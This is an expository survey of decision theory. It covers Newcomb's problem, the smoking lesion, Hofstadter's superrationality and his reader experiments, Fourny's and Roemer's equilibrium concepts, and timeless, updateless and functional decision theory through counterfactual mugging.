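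Neal tests this position with a lesion that affects how people reason. Everyone wants to smoke, and everyone knows smoking is harmless but correlated with cancer. The lesion makes people more likely to reason as causal decision theorists do, and so to smoke. No craving distinguishes smokers from non-smokers, so an evidentialist should refrain. Neal thinks smoking is still the right choice.

Ahmed considers it absurd that a lesion could make people smoke by affecting which decision theory they follow. If a lesion makes people smoke more, it should do so even among people who have never heard of the correlation, and for them the choice of decision theory makes no difference. Neal answers that we can suppose everyone has heard of it. Eells objected separately that a lesion could not affect which decision rule a *rational* person follows. Neal replies that careful people have disagreed about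 the right rule for decades, so many of them must be making mistakes.

The case seems coherent, if far-fetched, but it is not a decisive objection. The intuition in favour of smoking was strong when the lesion caused only a craving. If the lesion also affects how people reason about whether to smoke, the problem is much closer to Newcomb's, and an evidentialist who takes one box can defend not smoking without much difficulty.

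### When an agent can predict herself

Jeffrey's formula is undefined when P(A) is zero, because calculating P(S | A) then involves dividing by zero. An agent who is certain that she won't do something therefore can't evaluate doing it. Suppose she can take either $1 or $100 and is certain that she will take the $1. She can't assign a value to taking the $100, so she takes the $1. Spohn pointed out in 1977 that beliefs this extreme could lead an evidentialist to do anything.

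One way to avoid this problem is to deny, as the philosopher Isaac Levi did, that someone who is still deliberating has probabilities for her own acts. But this would also deprive evidentialists of their formula, since P(S | A) is defined in terms of P(A). Joyce thinks deliberating agents can have these probabilities, though causal decision theory doesn't need them.

Evidentialists more often reply that nobody is ever completely certain what she will do. For example, a cosmic ray might strike her brain and make her take the $100. Yudkowsky and Soares turn this reply into a new problem. There is a tiny chance that a ray will make the agent do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done, and if this happens, she will need a $1,000 hospital check-up. Suppose she believes that she almost always takes the $1. If she takes the $100, a ray has probably struck her, and she will end up $900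 worse off. So she takes the $1, and her belief is accurate because she takes the $100 only when a ray strikes.

The same reasoning would sustain the opposite habit. An agent who expects to take the $100 treats taking the $1 as evidence of a ray, so she takes the $100. A causal agent takes the $100 whatever she expects to do, since her choice doesn't cause the ray.

However, the argument works only if the agent is extremely confident that she will take the $1. If rays strike one time in a million, she must already be more than about 99.999% sure. Few people are that sure of what they will do while they are still deciding. The problem is more serious for an agent who understands her own reasoning very well, because she could be that confident, and evidential decision theory then gives her no reason to change a bad habit.

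### How the predictor works

One-boxers rely on the link between choice and prediction, but Newcomb's story leaves open what creates that link. Neal thinks you should take both boxes if the predictor relies on statistics about people like you, but only one if she simulates your thoughts.

A predictor using group statistics can be accurate enough for evidential and causal decision theory to recommend different choices. In one of Neal's examples, 80% of people belong to a group in which 5% take one box, and 20% belong to a group in which 55% do. The predictor expects everyone in the smaller group to take one box, along with a randomly chosen 13.9% of the larger group. She is then right about 77% of one-boxers and 77% of two-boxers, far above the 50.05% accuracy beyond which the theories disagree. This requires no advanced technology, but participants must not know both their group and how the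 predictor treats it. If they did, their own choices would give them no further evidence about what is in the box.

Neal argues for taking both boxes with an "impersonal" version of the problem, in which the predictor makes the same forecast for everyone in a town, based on what most of its people choose. You know that 80% of the town makes the same choice, but not which one. If you see yourself as typical, your choice is probably the majority's, so an evidentialist takes one box. But either everyone in the town finds the million or nobody does, so the two-boxers always get $1,000 more than the one-boxers.

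This complicates the appeal to average results. Suppose there are many such towns and one-boxers are the majority in half of them. Across all the towns, one-boxers get $800,000 on average and two-boxers get $201,000, because most one-boxers live in towns where the box is full. But within every town, two-boxers do better. An evidentialist doesn't know which kind of town she lives in, so she uses the overall averages. A causal theorist compares people within a town, since choosing one box doesn't change which town you live in. The averages alone don't show which comparison should guide the choice, and the same is true when the predictor sorts people by education or brain size.

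Neal thinks that much higher accuracy, such as 99.99%, would require a detailed simulation of the participant's thoughts. He assumes that such a simulation would be conscious. In that case, you couldn't tell whether you were the real participant or the simulated one. If you are real, taking one box loses you $1,000. If you are simulated, it *causes* the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real participant's box. With even odds, the average gain is

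0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500,

so a causal decision theorist should also take one box, provided that she would care about the real participant's winnings even if she were the simulation.

If Neal is right, the strong intuition that we should take one box when the predictor is almost perfect is no evidence for evidential decision theory, because causal decision theory then also recommends one-boxing. But his argument depends on a disputed view of consciousness and on the claim that only simulation could be so accurate. It also doesn't help a causal agent cooperate with her twin, because she earns $1,000 more by defecting even if she can't tell which twin she is.

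### Spohn's causal argument for one box

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn defends one-boxing on causal grounds that don't involve simulation. He had been a committed two-boxer since 1976, but came to find it "self-pitying" to complain that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Spohn (2012) argues that causal theorists' diagrams fail to separate the decision from the act, although a decision is a state of mind that can come well before the act and have effects of its own.

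The argument is easiest to follow in Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist offers you $10,000 if, by midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin will make you ill for a few hours but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will check your intention, and you keep the money whether or not you drink. If you leave the decision until noon, you will have no reason to drink. You can foresee this now, which makes the intention hard to form. Spohn answers that you should decide before midnight to drink, and that being decided includes refusing to reconsider. This decision causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking, and the money outweighs the illness.

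Spohn draws Newcomb's problem in the same way, with one arrow from your decision to your act and another from your decision to the prediction. If Spohn's diagram is right, deciding to take one box helps cause the million to be in it. In Eells's diagram, some earlier factor causes both the prediction and your decision, so your decision has no effect on what is in the box.

He insists that this is still causal decision theory. If a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, he thinks you should smoke. But if the desire caused cancer by some route other than smoking, he thinks you should avoid having the desire and so not smoke. A correlation matters to him only when the decision is the common cause.

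Spohn's account faces a difficulty because people in Newcomb's problem may hear about the boxes only after the prediction. He suggests that they may have been committed to taking one box all along without having thought about it, just as you believed there were no polar bears in Africa before anyone asked you. He admits that this may be the weak part of his account. Neal objects that people can reconsider an earlier view and reach a quite different conclusion.

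Spohn's argument therefore seems stronger for the toxin puzzle, where you can decide before the scan. In Newcomb's problem, it works only if the predictor detected a decision you had already made. If she detected only the traits that later led you to decide, Eells's diagram is correct and a causal theorist has no reason to leave the $1,000. *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox*, a reply to Spohn, also supports one-boxing, but aims to stay closer to Nozick's story by adding non-causal knowledge to the causal model. A strict causal decision theorist would probably reject that addition if it let the act bear on the prediction without causing it.

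## Hofstadter's superrationality

Evidential decision theorists cooperate with a twin because cooperating is good evidence that the twin cooperates too. Hofstadter reached the same conclusion from the idea that a valid argument must convince every rational person who follows it. He first argued this in a June 1983 *Scientific American* column. *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter 1985) reprints the column with an account of his disputes with friends who thought he was wrong.

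Hofstadter's version of the prisoner's dilemma has twenty players who can't communicate. Each sends in one letter, C for cooperate or D for defect, which is their move against each of the other nineteen. In each pairing, both players get $3 if they both cooperate and $1 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $5 and the cooperator gets nothing. Everyone gets $57 if all twenty cooperate and $19 if all twenty defect. Defection still dominates, because a player who switches from C to D gains $2 against every cooperator and $1 against every defector.

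Hofstadter argues for cooperating as follows:

1. All the players decide by reasoning alone, and they all know this.
2. If reasoning settles what to do, it settles it for every rational player in the same position. Otherwise the conclusion would be a matter of taste.
3. The players are all in the same position, so they will all send the same letter.
4. The only possible outcomes are therefore twenty Cs and twenty Ds.
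5. Each player gets $57 if everyone sends C and $19 if everyone sends D, so C is the rational letter to send.

Each player must be rational, count on the others to be rational, count on them to expect the same of everyone else, and so on without end. Hofstadter calls such players superrational. He thinks a player can deal with the regress in one step, by noticing that the game is symmetric and asking which letter would be better for her if everybody sent it.

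### The answers in the sealed envelopes

Hofstadter admits that to many people this sounds like a belief in voodoo, as if your choice could make the others choose the same. He replies with the example of a schoolgirl in New Hampshire and a schoolboy in California who each divide 507 by 13. Neither influences the other, but both get 39 because arithmetic is the same in both places. So before she has finished, the girl can say that the boy will get the same answer she does.

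The same goes for answers that already exist. Suppose the other pupils' answers are on the table in sealed envelopes, and you are about to seal yours, which says 49. You find a mistake and change it to 39. You now expect the other envelopes to contain 39s, though only your estimate of their contents has changed. Hofstadter thinks a player should treat sealed Cs and Ds in the same way. If she concludes that D is better because the letters are fixed, she has to accept that the others reached this conclusion before her, and that the envelopes are full of Ds.

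He adds an analogy for a player who hopes to be the only defector. You and your friend Jane have almost identical taste in music, and two concerts fall on the same night. You badly want to go to one, and you would like Jane to go to the other and tell you about it. Her report would be useful because she shares your taste, but for the same reason she will choose the same concert as you. If she did go to the other one, her taste would be less like yours and you would have less reason to trust her report. Likewise, a player who sends D in the hope that everyone else sends C is relying on people she considers equally rational to reason differently from her.

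### The letter to twenty friends

Hofstadter sent this game to twenty friends, with prize money from the magazine, and expected most of them to cooperate. Fourteen defected and six cooperated. A defector won $5 for each of the six cooperators and $1 for each of the thirteen other defectors, or $43 in all. A cooperator won $3 for each of the five other cooperators, or $15.

Most of the defectors he quotes relied on dominance. David Policansky compared the game to a choice between two buttons, one of which always pays more. Sidney Nagel lost a night's sleep because he wanted to cooperate but couldn't justify it, since his choice wouldn't affect the others. Robert Axelrod, known for showing how well cooperative strategies do in repeated play, saw no reason to cooperate in a single round. The writer Martin Gardner defected with a sigh and said the problem was like Newcomb's.

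None of the cooperators whose reasons Hofstadter reports gave his argument. The philosopher Daniel Dennett said he would rather be the dupe who buys the Brooklyn Bridge than the swindler who sells it. Charles Brenner didn't want to go on record as a defector in an international magazine. Chris Morgan decided that the paradox had no solution and tossed a coin. Dennett and Brenner cared about things that the dollar payoffs left out, so strictly speaking they were playing a game with different payoffs.

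Scott Buresh came closest to Hofstadter's reasoning. He assumed that everyone else was thinking the same way he was. Since he felt inclined to cooperate about a third of the time, he correctly predicted six or seven cooperators, calculated that defecting would earn him about three times as much, and defected. Hofstadter objects that Buresh used his own thinking to predict the others' choices but then decided as if his choice had no bearing on theirs. On that kind of calculation, defecting earns more however many cooperators you predict.

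The result doesn't refute the argument, because a problem can have a right answer even if everyone gets it wrong. It does cast doubt on how often the argument applies, because the argument's first step requires that all the players decide by reasoning alone, and some of these players plainly didn't. Hofstadter partly blamed his letter, in which he told the players that they were all about equally bright. He later wished he had also told them that they were all rational and should ignore guilt and morality.

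### Superrational players among ordinary ones

A superrational player cooperates only with other superrational players. Hofstadter imagines "Type I" societies, whose members cooperate with other Type I members in a one-shot dilemma, and "Type II" societies, whose members always defect. A Type I player defects against a Type II opponent because she has no reason to expect her opponent to reason as she does. By the same logic, she should defect against someone like Dennett, who will cooperate whatever she concludes.

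Hofstadter's reasoning extends easily to a group in which only some players are superrational, though he doesn't work out this case himself. Suppose *k* of your nineteen fellow players are superrational, you know who they are, and the rest always defect. If the superrational players all cooperate, you get $3 × *k*. If they all defect, you get $19. Cooperating is better when *k* is at least seven. Nobody Hofstadter quotes accepted his argument before playing, so a superrational participant who knew her fellow players well would probably have defected.

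An evidentialist would also want to know about the other players, but only how likely each is to make the same choice as she does. With these payoffs, she should cooperate if that probability is above 5/7, or about 71%. The reason the choices match, such as a shared upbringing, temperament or gene, makes no difference to her.

Hofstadter's argument requires the players' choices to match because they reason the same way. If a gene made two people cooperate without affecting how they reasoned, each could learn something about the other from her own choice, but the argument wouldn't apply because shared reasoning wouldn't have led them to cooperate. The argument doesn't need statistics either, since someone who had never heard of anyone else playing the game could still follow the five steps. Because a lesion doesn't reason, the argument also gives the woman in the smoking lesion problem no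 reason to give up smoking.

Hofstadter himself sometimes mixes the two kinds of argument. He leads up to the five steps by asking how much you can infer about other people's choices from your own, and compares this to television networks predicting a national election from the early returns of a few eastern towns. In a later column he wrote that "to sample yourself is to sample the field". These evidential arguments suit real people better than an argument about ideal reasoners does, but they establish only a correlation, which may be too weak to justify cooperating.

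### When the answer is to roll a die

In some symmetric games, everyone does badly if they all act alike. Hofstadter's example is the Platonia dilemma, in which a trillionaire writes to twenty people who can't communicate or agree to share a prize. If exactly one of them sends a telegram, that person gets $1 billion. Otherwise, nobody gets anything. Superrational players therefore can't win if they all send a telegram or if none of them does.

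They can do better by sharing a *probability* of sending one. If each of *N* players sends a telegram with probability *p*, a given player wins when she sends one and nobody else does, and the chance of this is

*p* × (1 − *p*)^(*N* − 1).

This is highest when *p* is 1/*N*. With twenty players, each should roll a twenty-sided die and send a telegram only if a particular number comes up. Each player then has a 1.9% chance of winning, and the chance that anyone wins is about 38%.

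Many people object that a player who loses the die roll might as well send a telegram anyway, since she can't win without sending one. Hofstadter replies that a player who would do this never really decided to abide by the die. If all the players were like her, twenty telegrams would arrive. His answer assumes that it is rational to keep to a plan after learning that it can no longer benefit you, which a causal decision theorist would deny.

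Rolling a die doesn't help in the two-player version of Hofstadter's dilemma. If both players cooperate with probability *p*, each can expect 1 + 3*p* − *p*² dollars, which rises steadily to $3 when *p* is 1. But if a lone defector got $10 instead of $5, each player could expect 1 + 8*p* − 6*p*² dollars, which peaks at about $3.67 when *p* is 2/3, so superrational players would defect a third of the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) calls a dilemma "pure" if no such mixture beats universal cooperation. In a symmetric game, this means the reward for mutual cooperation is at least the average of what a lone defector and a lone cooperator get.

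Hofstadter tried a similar game on his readers. He offered a lottery with a prize of $1,000,000 divided by the total number of entries, and let people claim as many entries as they liked on a single postcard. He guessed that about 10,000 readers would think about it seriously. Each of them should have rolled a die with 6,667 sides and claimed one entry if the right side came up, which would have made the expected prize nearly $520,000. Instead, he received more than 2,000 postcards. A little over half of them claimed a single entry, but dozens of readers competed to name the largest number they could, and the prize shrank to practically nothing.

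### Wolf's dilemma

Hofstadter's friend Bob Wolf, a mathematician, thought that defecting was clearly right. When Hofstadter pressed him, Wolf invented a game in which people can fail to cooperate even though nobody is tempted to exploit anyone. Twenty former classmates each sit alone with a button. Anyone who pushes it gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if even one person does, those who held back get nothing. Hofstadter thought it was obvious that you should hold back. Wolf said he would push, even if the others were all logicians.

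Pushing while everyone else holds back would cost you $900, so the only reason to push is the fear that someone else will. Hofstadter describes how this fear can reinforce itself, which he calls "reverberant doubt". You suspect that one of the others might waver, and this makes you waver slightly. Since you are typical, you infer that everyone is wavering slightly. It now seems quite likely that somebody will push, so you had better push, and everyone else will reach the same conclusion. Hofstadter suspects that a group of slow thinkers would do better than a brilliant group, who would see the danger sooner.

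Doubt doesn't have to escalate, though. If each of the nineteen others has an independent chance *e* of pushing, holding back is worth (1 − *e*)^19 × $1,000. When *e* is 2%, this is about $680, so a small doubt gives neither you nor anyone else who makes the same calculation a reason to push. Pushing becomes better only when *e* is above about 11%, so doubt can escalate only if it starts out that large or if people overreact to it. The threshold is lower in larger groups. With a thousand other players it falls to about 0.23%, so even 99% confidence that each of them will hold back would be too little.

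### The symmetry objection

Before Hofstadter, the philosopher Lawrence Davis defended a similar argument in 1977, also based on the likeness between players. The economist Ken Binmore published a long rebuttal of this kind of reasoning in 1994. He grants that rational players in a symmetric game will act alike, but denies that this gives them a reason to cooperate.

Hofstadter discards the outcomes of the two-player game in which the players make different moves, then picks the better of the two that remain. The objection is that he discards them too soon. To find out whether cooperating is rational, a player has to compare it with her alternatives, including defecting while her partner cooperates. This comparison leads both players to defect. They then make the same move, as symmetry requires, but get the worse of the two symmetric outcomes. If some device forced both players to make the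 same move, they would be choosing between $3 and $1, and this would no longer be a prisoner's dilemma.

Binmore (2015), in *Why all the fuss?*, finds the same mistake in Kant's principle that you should act only on rules you could will everyone to follow. He says his mother made it too when she used to ask, "Suppose everybody behaved like that?" He agrees that it would be bad if everybody did, but replies, "I am not everybody; I am just me."

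A defender of Hofstadter can reply that Binmore's comparison asks the player to suppose something impossible. She could physically send D while her partner sends C, but she is trying to work out what reason requires, and it can't require different choices from two players in exactly the same position. When Binmore imagines how she would do if she defected, he holds her partner's choice fixed and gives up the similarity between the players. Hofstadter keeps the similarity and lets the partner's choice vary. They again disagree about what to hold constant when asking what would happen "if" a player acted in a certain way.

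The reply makes sense of Hofstadter's comparison but doesn't prove it is the right one. His arithmetic example helps less here, because both sides agree on how to divide 507 by 13 but disagree about how to work out what a rational player should do. A defector can accept that reason gives everyone the same answer and insist that the answer is D. The concert story won't persuade her either, because she expects all the others to defect, as she does, and thinks that's a pity. The logician Raymond Smullyan told Hofstadter that he would defect even against his own clone.

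Hofstadter came close to conceding the point. He compared his faith in the argument to being convinced that the sentence "This sentence is true" is true, when you can just as consistently take it to be false. He suggested that existing logic may not settle whether to cooperate, and that we may have to add cooperation as a new axiom, as geometers do with the parallel postulate. He guessed that civilisations that accepted the axiom would outlast those that didn't. If so, people have a good reason to want their society to be superrational, but a causal decision theorist could agree, since this reason is about the effects of a society's beliefs.

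### Making the idea precise

According to the superrationality entry on the forum LessWrong, Hofstadter argued from examples and never published a full theory. Yudkowsky shared Hofstadter's basic intuition and developed it into timeless decision theory and later functional decision theory. Other researchers have tried to turn superrationality into a solution concept for games, a rule that picks out the outcomes rational players would reach.

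This is easiest in symmetric games, where all players have the same options and swapping them around changes nothing. Fourny (2017), in *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*, defines a "Hofstadter equilibrium" as the outcome in which everyone plays the strategy *s* that maximises

*u*(*s*, *s*, …, *s*),

where *u* is the payoff each player gets if they all play *s*. The standard concept is the Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing her strategy while the others kept theirs. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players cooperate in the Hofstadter equilibrium and defect in the Nash equilibrium. *Symmetry warrants rational cooperation by co-action in Social Dilemmas* (2015) also defends cooperation between selfish players on the basis of their symmetry.

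Tohmé and Viglizzo prove in *Superrational types* (2018) that every symmetric game has at least one superrational outcome. They think it is unclear whether this concept or Nash's is better. One difficulty is that two strategies can tie. If two drivers who meet on a road are equally safe when both keep left and when both keep right, Hofstadter's reasoning doesn't tell them which side to choose. Fourny avoids the problem by leaving out games with ties.

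Real players are rarely in exactly the same position. The economist John Roemer has developed a "Kantian equilibrium" that allows for this, mostly for cases where people choose an amount, such as hours of work. Suppose two people fish the same lake for *x* and *y* hours, and the first earns *x*(12 − *x* − *y*) and the second *y*(12 − *x* − *y*), so each extra hour by either person lowers both people's hourly earnings. In the Nash equilibrium, each fishes for 4 hours and earns 16. If each instead chooses the number of hours they would like *both* of them to fish, each fishes for 3 hours and earns 18.

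When people differ in skill or in how much they dislike the work, they needn't all choose the same amount. In Roemer's main version, a set of choices is an equilibrium if nobody would want everyone to scale their amount up or down by the same factor. He proved that, under fairly general conditions, nobody can then do better without somebody else doing worse. Roemer keeps Hofstadter's question, but he doesn't think logic compels rational, selfish people to ask it. His Kantians ask it because they see themselves as part of a joint effort and trust the others to ask it too.

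Fourny stays closer to Hofstadter by keeping the players selfish. He assumes that they are rational and predict one another correctly, not only in the actual world but in every possible one. If a player had chosen differently, the other would have foreseen it. He calls the result a perfectly transparent equilibrium and presents the reasoning behind it as neither causal nor evidential. To find the equilibrium, you

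1. work out the highest payoff that each player can guarantee herself whatever the other does,
2. delete every outcome that gives a player less than this,
3. repeat the process with the remaining outcomes until at most one is left.

In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting guarantees $1, so you delete the outcomes in which someone gets nothing. Only mutual cooperation and mutual defection remain. Cooperating now guarantees $3, so you delete mutual defection.

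The procedure also works in one of Fourny's games where the players' positions differ. The row player's payoff comes first in each cell, and higher numbers are better.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 6, 8 | 1, 2 | 4, 4 |
| Middle | 3, 1 | 0, 7 | 2, 3 |
| Bottom | 7, 0 | 8, 5 | 5, 6 |

The Nash equilibrium is bottom right, where the row player gets 5 and the column player gets 6. The row player can guarantee herself 5 by choosing Bottom, and the column player can guarantee herself 3 by choosing Right. Eliminating the outcomes that give either player less than this leaves (6, 8), (8, 5) and (5, 6). Only one of these is in the top row, so choosing Top now guarantees the row player 6, and choosing Left guarantees the column player 8. This leaves only the top left outcome, which both players prefer to the Nash equilibrium.

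Fourny proves that there is never more than one such equilibrium, that no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for another, and that in symmetric games it agrees with Hofstadter's. But some games have no such equilibrium, including chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each would most like to drive straight on while the other swerves. Fourny notes in *Common Counterfactual Belief of Rationality Subsumes Superrationality On Symmetric Games* (2017) that both drivers swerve in the Hofstadter equilibrium. His own procedure first deletes the crash, since swerving guarantees something better. Driving on then seems to guarantee each driver the best payoff, because in every remaining outcome where one drives on, the other swerves. But every remaining outcome gives at least one driver less than the best payoff, so the procedure deletes them all. Hofstadter's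 drivers avoid this problem because they consider only outcomes in which both do the same thing.

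## Timeless, updateless and functional decision theory

Hofstadter's players cooperate because they expect anyone who reasons as they do to reach the same answer. Other writers have since tried to generalize this into a decision rule that also covers predictors and games that aren't symmetric. They agree that you should consider what would happen if the computation behind your choice gave each possible output everywhere someone runs it or accurately models it.

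Yudkowsky and Soares list several forerunners, including the philosopher David Gauthier and the computer scientist Gary Drescher, whose book *Good and Real* came out in 2006. They credit Drescher with a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. By 2009, people on LessWrong were discussing a "timeless decision theory" that Yudkowsky had not yet published. Wei Dai thought it unlikely to appear soon and proposed an alternative, now called updateless decision theory, in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai 2009). Yudkowsky replied that August with a short post, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, and published a full account the next year. Functional decision theory succeeded both in 2017. Soares and Levinstein made a shorter case for it that year, and a philosophy journal published their paper in 2020.

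### A node for the computation

*Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) starts from a gap in ordinary causal diagrams. Suppose a calculator in Mongolia and another on Neptune are about to multiply 678 by 987 at the same moment, too far apart for a signal to pass between them in time. You have inspected both, transistor by transistor, and are satisfied that they work. You haven't done the multiplication yourself, but someone you trust has told you that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168.

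You therefore give each answer a 50% chance of appearing on each screen, but you are nearly certain that the screens will agree. Yudkowsky points out that you wouldn't pay even ten cents for a ticket worth $100 if Mongolia shows 669,186 and Neptune shows 669,168. In a standard causal diagram, however, once you know the complete state of two separate machines, your remaining uncertainty about one should be independent of your remaining uncertainty about the other, as with two dice. The screens would then have a 50% chance of disagreeing, and the ticket would be worth $25.

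You have already accounted for the factory that made the calculators, so it can't explain why their screens match. You are missing a fact of arithmetic. Yudkowsky therefore adds a node to the diagram for the product of 678 and 987, with an arrow from it to each screen. The diagram gives the wrong odds without this node, but including it doesn't mean he thinks numbers exist somewhere and physically act on calculators.

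Someone making a decision is carrying out a computation whose result she doesn't yet know. Timeless decision theory adds a node for that result to the causal graph, with arrows to her own act and to every place where someone else runs the same computation or models it accurately. She works out how the world would go under each possible result and chooses the one under which it goes best. Yudkowsky presents this as a formal version of Hofstadter's superrationality.

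### Subjunctive dependence

Yudkowsky and Soares later wrote that when two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of each "subjunctively depends" on that function. In their example, two calculators on opposite sides of the globe are adding 6288 and 1048. If you see one display 7336, you can be fairly sure that the other will too. A cosmic ray could change one calculator's answer, but this possibility only weakens the link.

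They use two further examples to show what does and doesn't count as subjunctive dependence. In the first, a scribe in Paris is waiting to write down whatever the calculator there displays. What she writes depends causally on the calculator, and it also depends on the sum, since she would have written something else if the sum had been different. They therefore count causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence. In the second, the calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo are both pink by coincidence. If the scribe had bought a green calculator, the one in Tokyo would still be pink, so the colours are correlated without depending on anything in common.

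Subjunctive dependence doesn't require a shared history either. If humans and aliens had discovered arithmetic independently at opposite ends of the universe, their calculators would still agree. This matters for cooperation between agents who have never had any contact.

A predictor fits the same pattern if she bases her forecast on a good enough representation of you, which might be a mental picture, a page of notes or a computer simulation. To the extent that the representation matches your reasoning, her forecast and your choice are related in the same way as the two displays.

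### The formula

The difference from causal decision theory is easiest to see with the two formulas side by side. Let *x* be everything the agent has observed, and let O be a possible outcome. The causal formula is

EU(A) = sum over O of P(O | do(act = A), *x*) × U(O).

The functional formula is

EU(A) = sum over O of P(O | do(F(*x*) = A)) × U(O),

where F is the agent's own decision function and F(*x*) is its output when the input is *x*.

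The formulas differ in two ways. First, the agents intervene on different nodes. A causal agent sets her physical act and lets only the effects of that act change, while a functional agent sets the output of her function and lets everything that depends on it change. Soares and Levinstein describe the functional approach as intervening on the algorithm instead of the action.

The other difference is how the agent uses her observations. A causal agent updates on *x*, discarding the possibilities that *x* rules out, and then compares her acts within those that remain. A functional agent keeps all the possibilities at this stage and uses *x* to identify which output she is choosing, the one her function gives for that input. This makes no difference in the ordinary Newcomb's problem, where she sees nothing informative before choosing, but it does in counterfactual mugging, described below.

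The two theories and evidential decision theory all recommend the same act whenever everything correlated with an act is also caused by it. This is true of most everyday choices, such as whether to carry an umbrella.

The functional formula can look circular because the output of F depends on the agent's model of the world, and that model contains a variable for the output of F. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the agent needs only a name for this output, not its value. A 1938 theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene shows how to write programs that contain accurate descriptions of themselves.

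### The graphs for Newcomb's problem and the twin dilemma

In both problems, the functional graph puts the function's output where the causal graph has the agent's character.

| | Causal graph | Functional graph |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Character → your choice; character → forecast → closed box | Output of F → your choice; output of F → forecast → closed box |
| Twin dilemma | Shared character → your move; shared character → twin's move | Output of F → your move; output of F → twin's move |
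| Where you intervene | On your own choice or move, after cutting the arrow into it | On the output of F |
| What changes | Only your own branch | Both branches |

In Newcomb's problem, setting the output to "one box" gives a 99% chance that the forecast was "one box" and the closed box is full, compared with 1% for setting it to "both boxes". In the twin dilemma, both players make whichever move the output is set to. An agent using functional decision theory therefore takes one box and cooperates.

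Her expected payoffs are the same as an evidentialist's, $990,000 against $11,000 in Newcomb's problem, but only because the whole correlation runs through the function in both cases. Let *g* be the chance that the predictor is using an accurate model of your function, and suppose that otherwise she fills the box by some unrelated method. Setting the output to "one box" then raises the chance that the box is full by *g*, so taking one box is worth

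*g* × $1,000,000 − $1,000

more than taking both. A functional agent should take one box if *g* is above one in a thousand, but her decision depends on *g* and not on the predictor's success rate. One of Neal's predictors used group statistics and was right about 77% of the time. A functional agent would take both boxes from that predictor, as long as the statistics didn't come from people who share her decision function, whereas an evidentialist would take one.

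A natural objection is that a functional agent who knows she takes one box is already 99% sure that the money is there, so she should take the extra $1,000 too. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that to evaluate taking both boxes, she has to suppose that her function outputs "both boxes", and on that supposition the closed box is probably empty. She refuses to imagine her choice changing while an accurate forecast of it stays the same, but she doesn't think that her choice sends a signal into the past. They compare a changed choice with an unchanged forecast to a working calculator that shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 although the sum is still 7336.

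They answer the dominance argument in the same way. To say that one option beats another "with the state held fixed", you must first decide what to hold fixed. Taking both boxes dominates if you hold the forecast fixed, but taking one box dominates if you hold fixed the *match* between forecast and choice. They conclude that dominance can't serve as a neutral test between the theories. This seems right, but it also means they can't use their own version of dominance against a causal theorist.

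### Taking one box and smoking

Gibbard and Harper thought that nobody could consistently take one box in Newcomb's problem and also smoke in the smoking lesion problem, but an agent who follows functional decision theory does both. The output of her decision function affects whether she smokes but not whether she gets cancer, because the lesion doesn't model her reasoning. Refraining wouldn't change her risk of cancer, so she smokes.

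Yudkowsky argues that even a causal agent should see a difference between the two problems. She would commit to taking one box if she could do so before the forecast, but she would not commit to never smoking, even before the cancer had developed, because that commitment would not improve her health.

Yudkowsky also uses an example with chewing gum, since in real life smoking does cause cancer. A certain gene makes people prone to fatal throat abscesses and also makes them chew gum. Among people with the gene, 89% of those who chew gum die of an abscess, compared with 99% of those who don't. Among people without it, the figures are 8% and 11%. Gum gives both groups some protection, but most people who chew it have the gene, so it is alarming to learn that a friend has started chewing it.

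A simple evidentialist avoids gum because doing so would be a sign that she lacks the gene. But suppose that everyone with the gene decides by the same computation, and that she may be one of them. If that computation's output were "avoid gum", they would all avoid it, so avoiding gum would no longer be a sign of lacking the gene, and more of them would die. Yudkowsky therefore argues that evidential and causal theorists make the same mistake of imagining that one computation gives two different outputs. The evidentialist imagines that she avoids gum while others who run her computation chew it, and the causal theorist imagines that she takes one box while the predictor's simulation of her takes both.

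### Meeting Death again

The Death in Damascus problem is also easier for a functional agent. In her model, her function's output affects both her own destination and the entry in Death's book, so she never imagines herself in one city and Death in the other. She dies whether she flees or stays, but fleeing also costs her the $1 fare, so she stays, without the wavering of a causal agent.

This saves her only a dollar, but Soares and Levinstein also discuss a case from Ahmed in which more is at stake. Travelling to Aleppo is now free, and someone offers to sell you a coin for $1. Death can predict whether you will buy the coin but not how it will land. If you buy the coin and flip it to choose your city, you have an even chance of surviving, and your expected value is 0.5 × $1,000 − $1, or $499. If you don't buy it, you will certainly die. Functional and evidential agents both buy the coin.

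A causal agent who deliberates as Joyce describes doesn't buy the coin. She treats Death's location as independent of where she goes, so whatever odds she gives to Death being in each city, at least one city seems to offer her an even chance of survival or better. Going there seems worth at least $500, so the coin isn't worth a dollar to her.

Schwarz replies that most causal decision theorists would deny that their theory gets such cases wrong. But someone who refuses to pay a dollar for a 50% chance of survival, expecting to die otherwise, seems to need a better excuse than someone who takes two boxes, since the two-boxer can at least say that she never had a chance of getting the million.

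### Counterfactual mugging

Timeless and updateless decision theory give the same answers in all the problems so far. They give different answers in counterfactual mugging, a puzzle Vladimir Nesov posted on LessWrong in 2009. A predictor you know to be honest and reliable tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she gives you $10,000, but only if she predicted that you would pay her $100 on tails. If it lands tails, she asks you for the $100. The coin has landed tails, and you will never meet her again.

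An agent who follows timeless decision theory updates on what she sees. She now knows the coin landed tails, so she drops heads from her calculation. No output of her computation can now win her the $10,000, however well the predictor has modelled her. Paying would just cost her $100, so she refuses.

An updateless agent works out what her response to "tails" is worth across both ways the coin could have landed. If she is disposed to pay, she can expect

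0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950,

and if she is disposed to refuse, she gets nothing. So she pays. The predictor doesn't have to be perfect, either. If she is right with probability *a*, whichever disposition you have, being someone who pays is worth $5,000 × *a* − $50, and being someone who refuses is worth $5,000 × (1 − *a*). Paying is better when *a* is above 50.5%.

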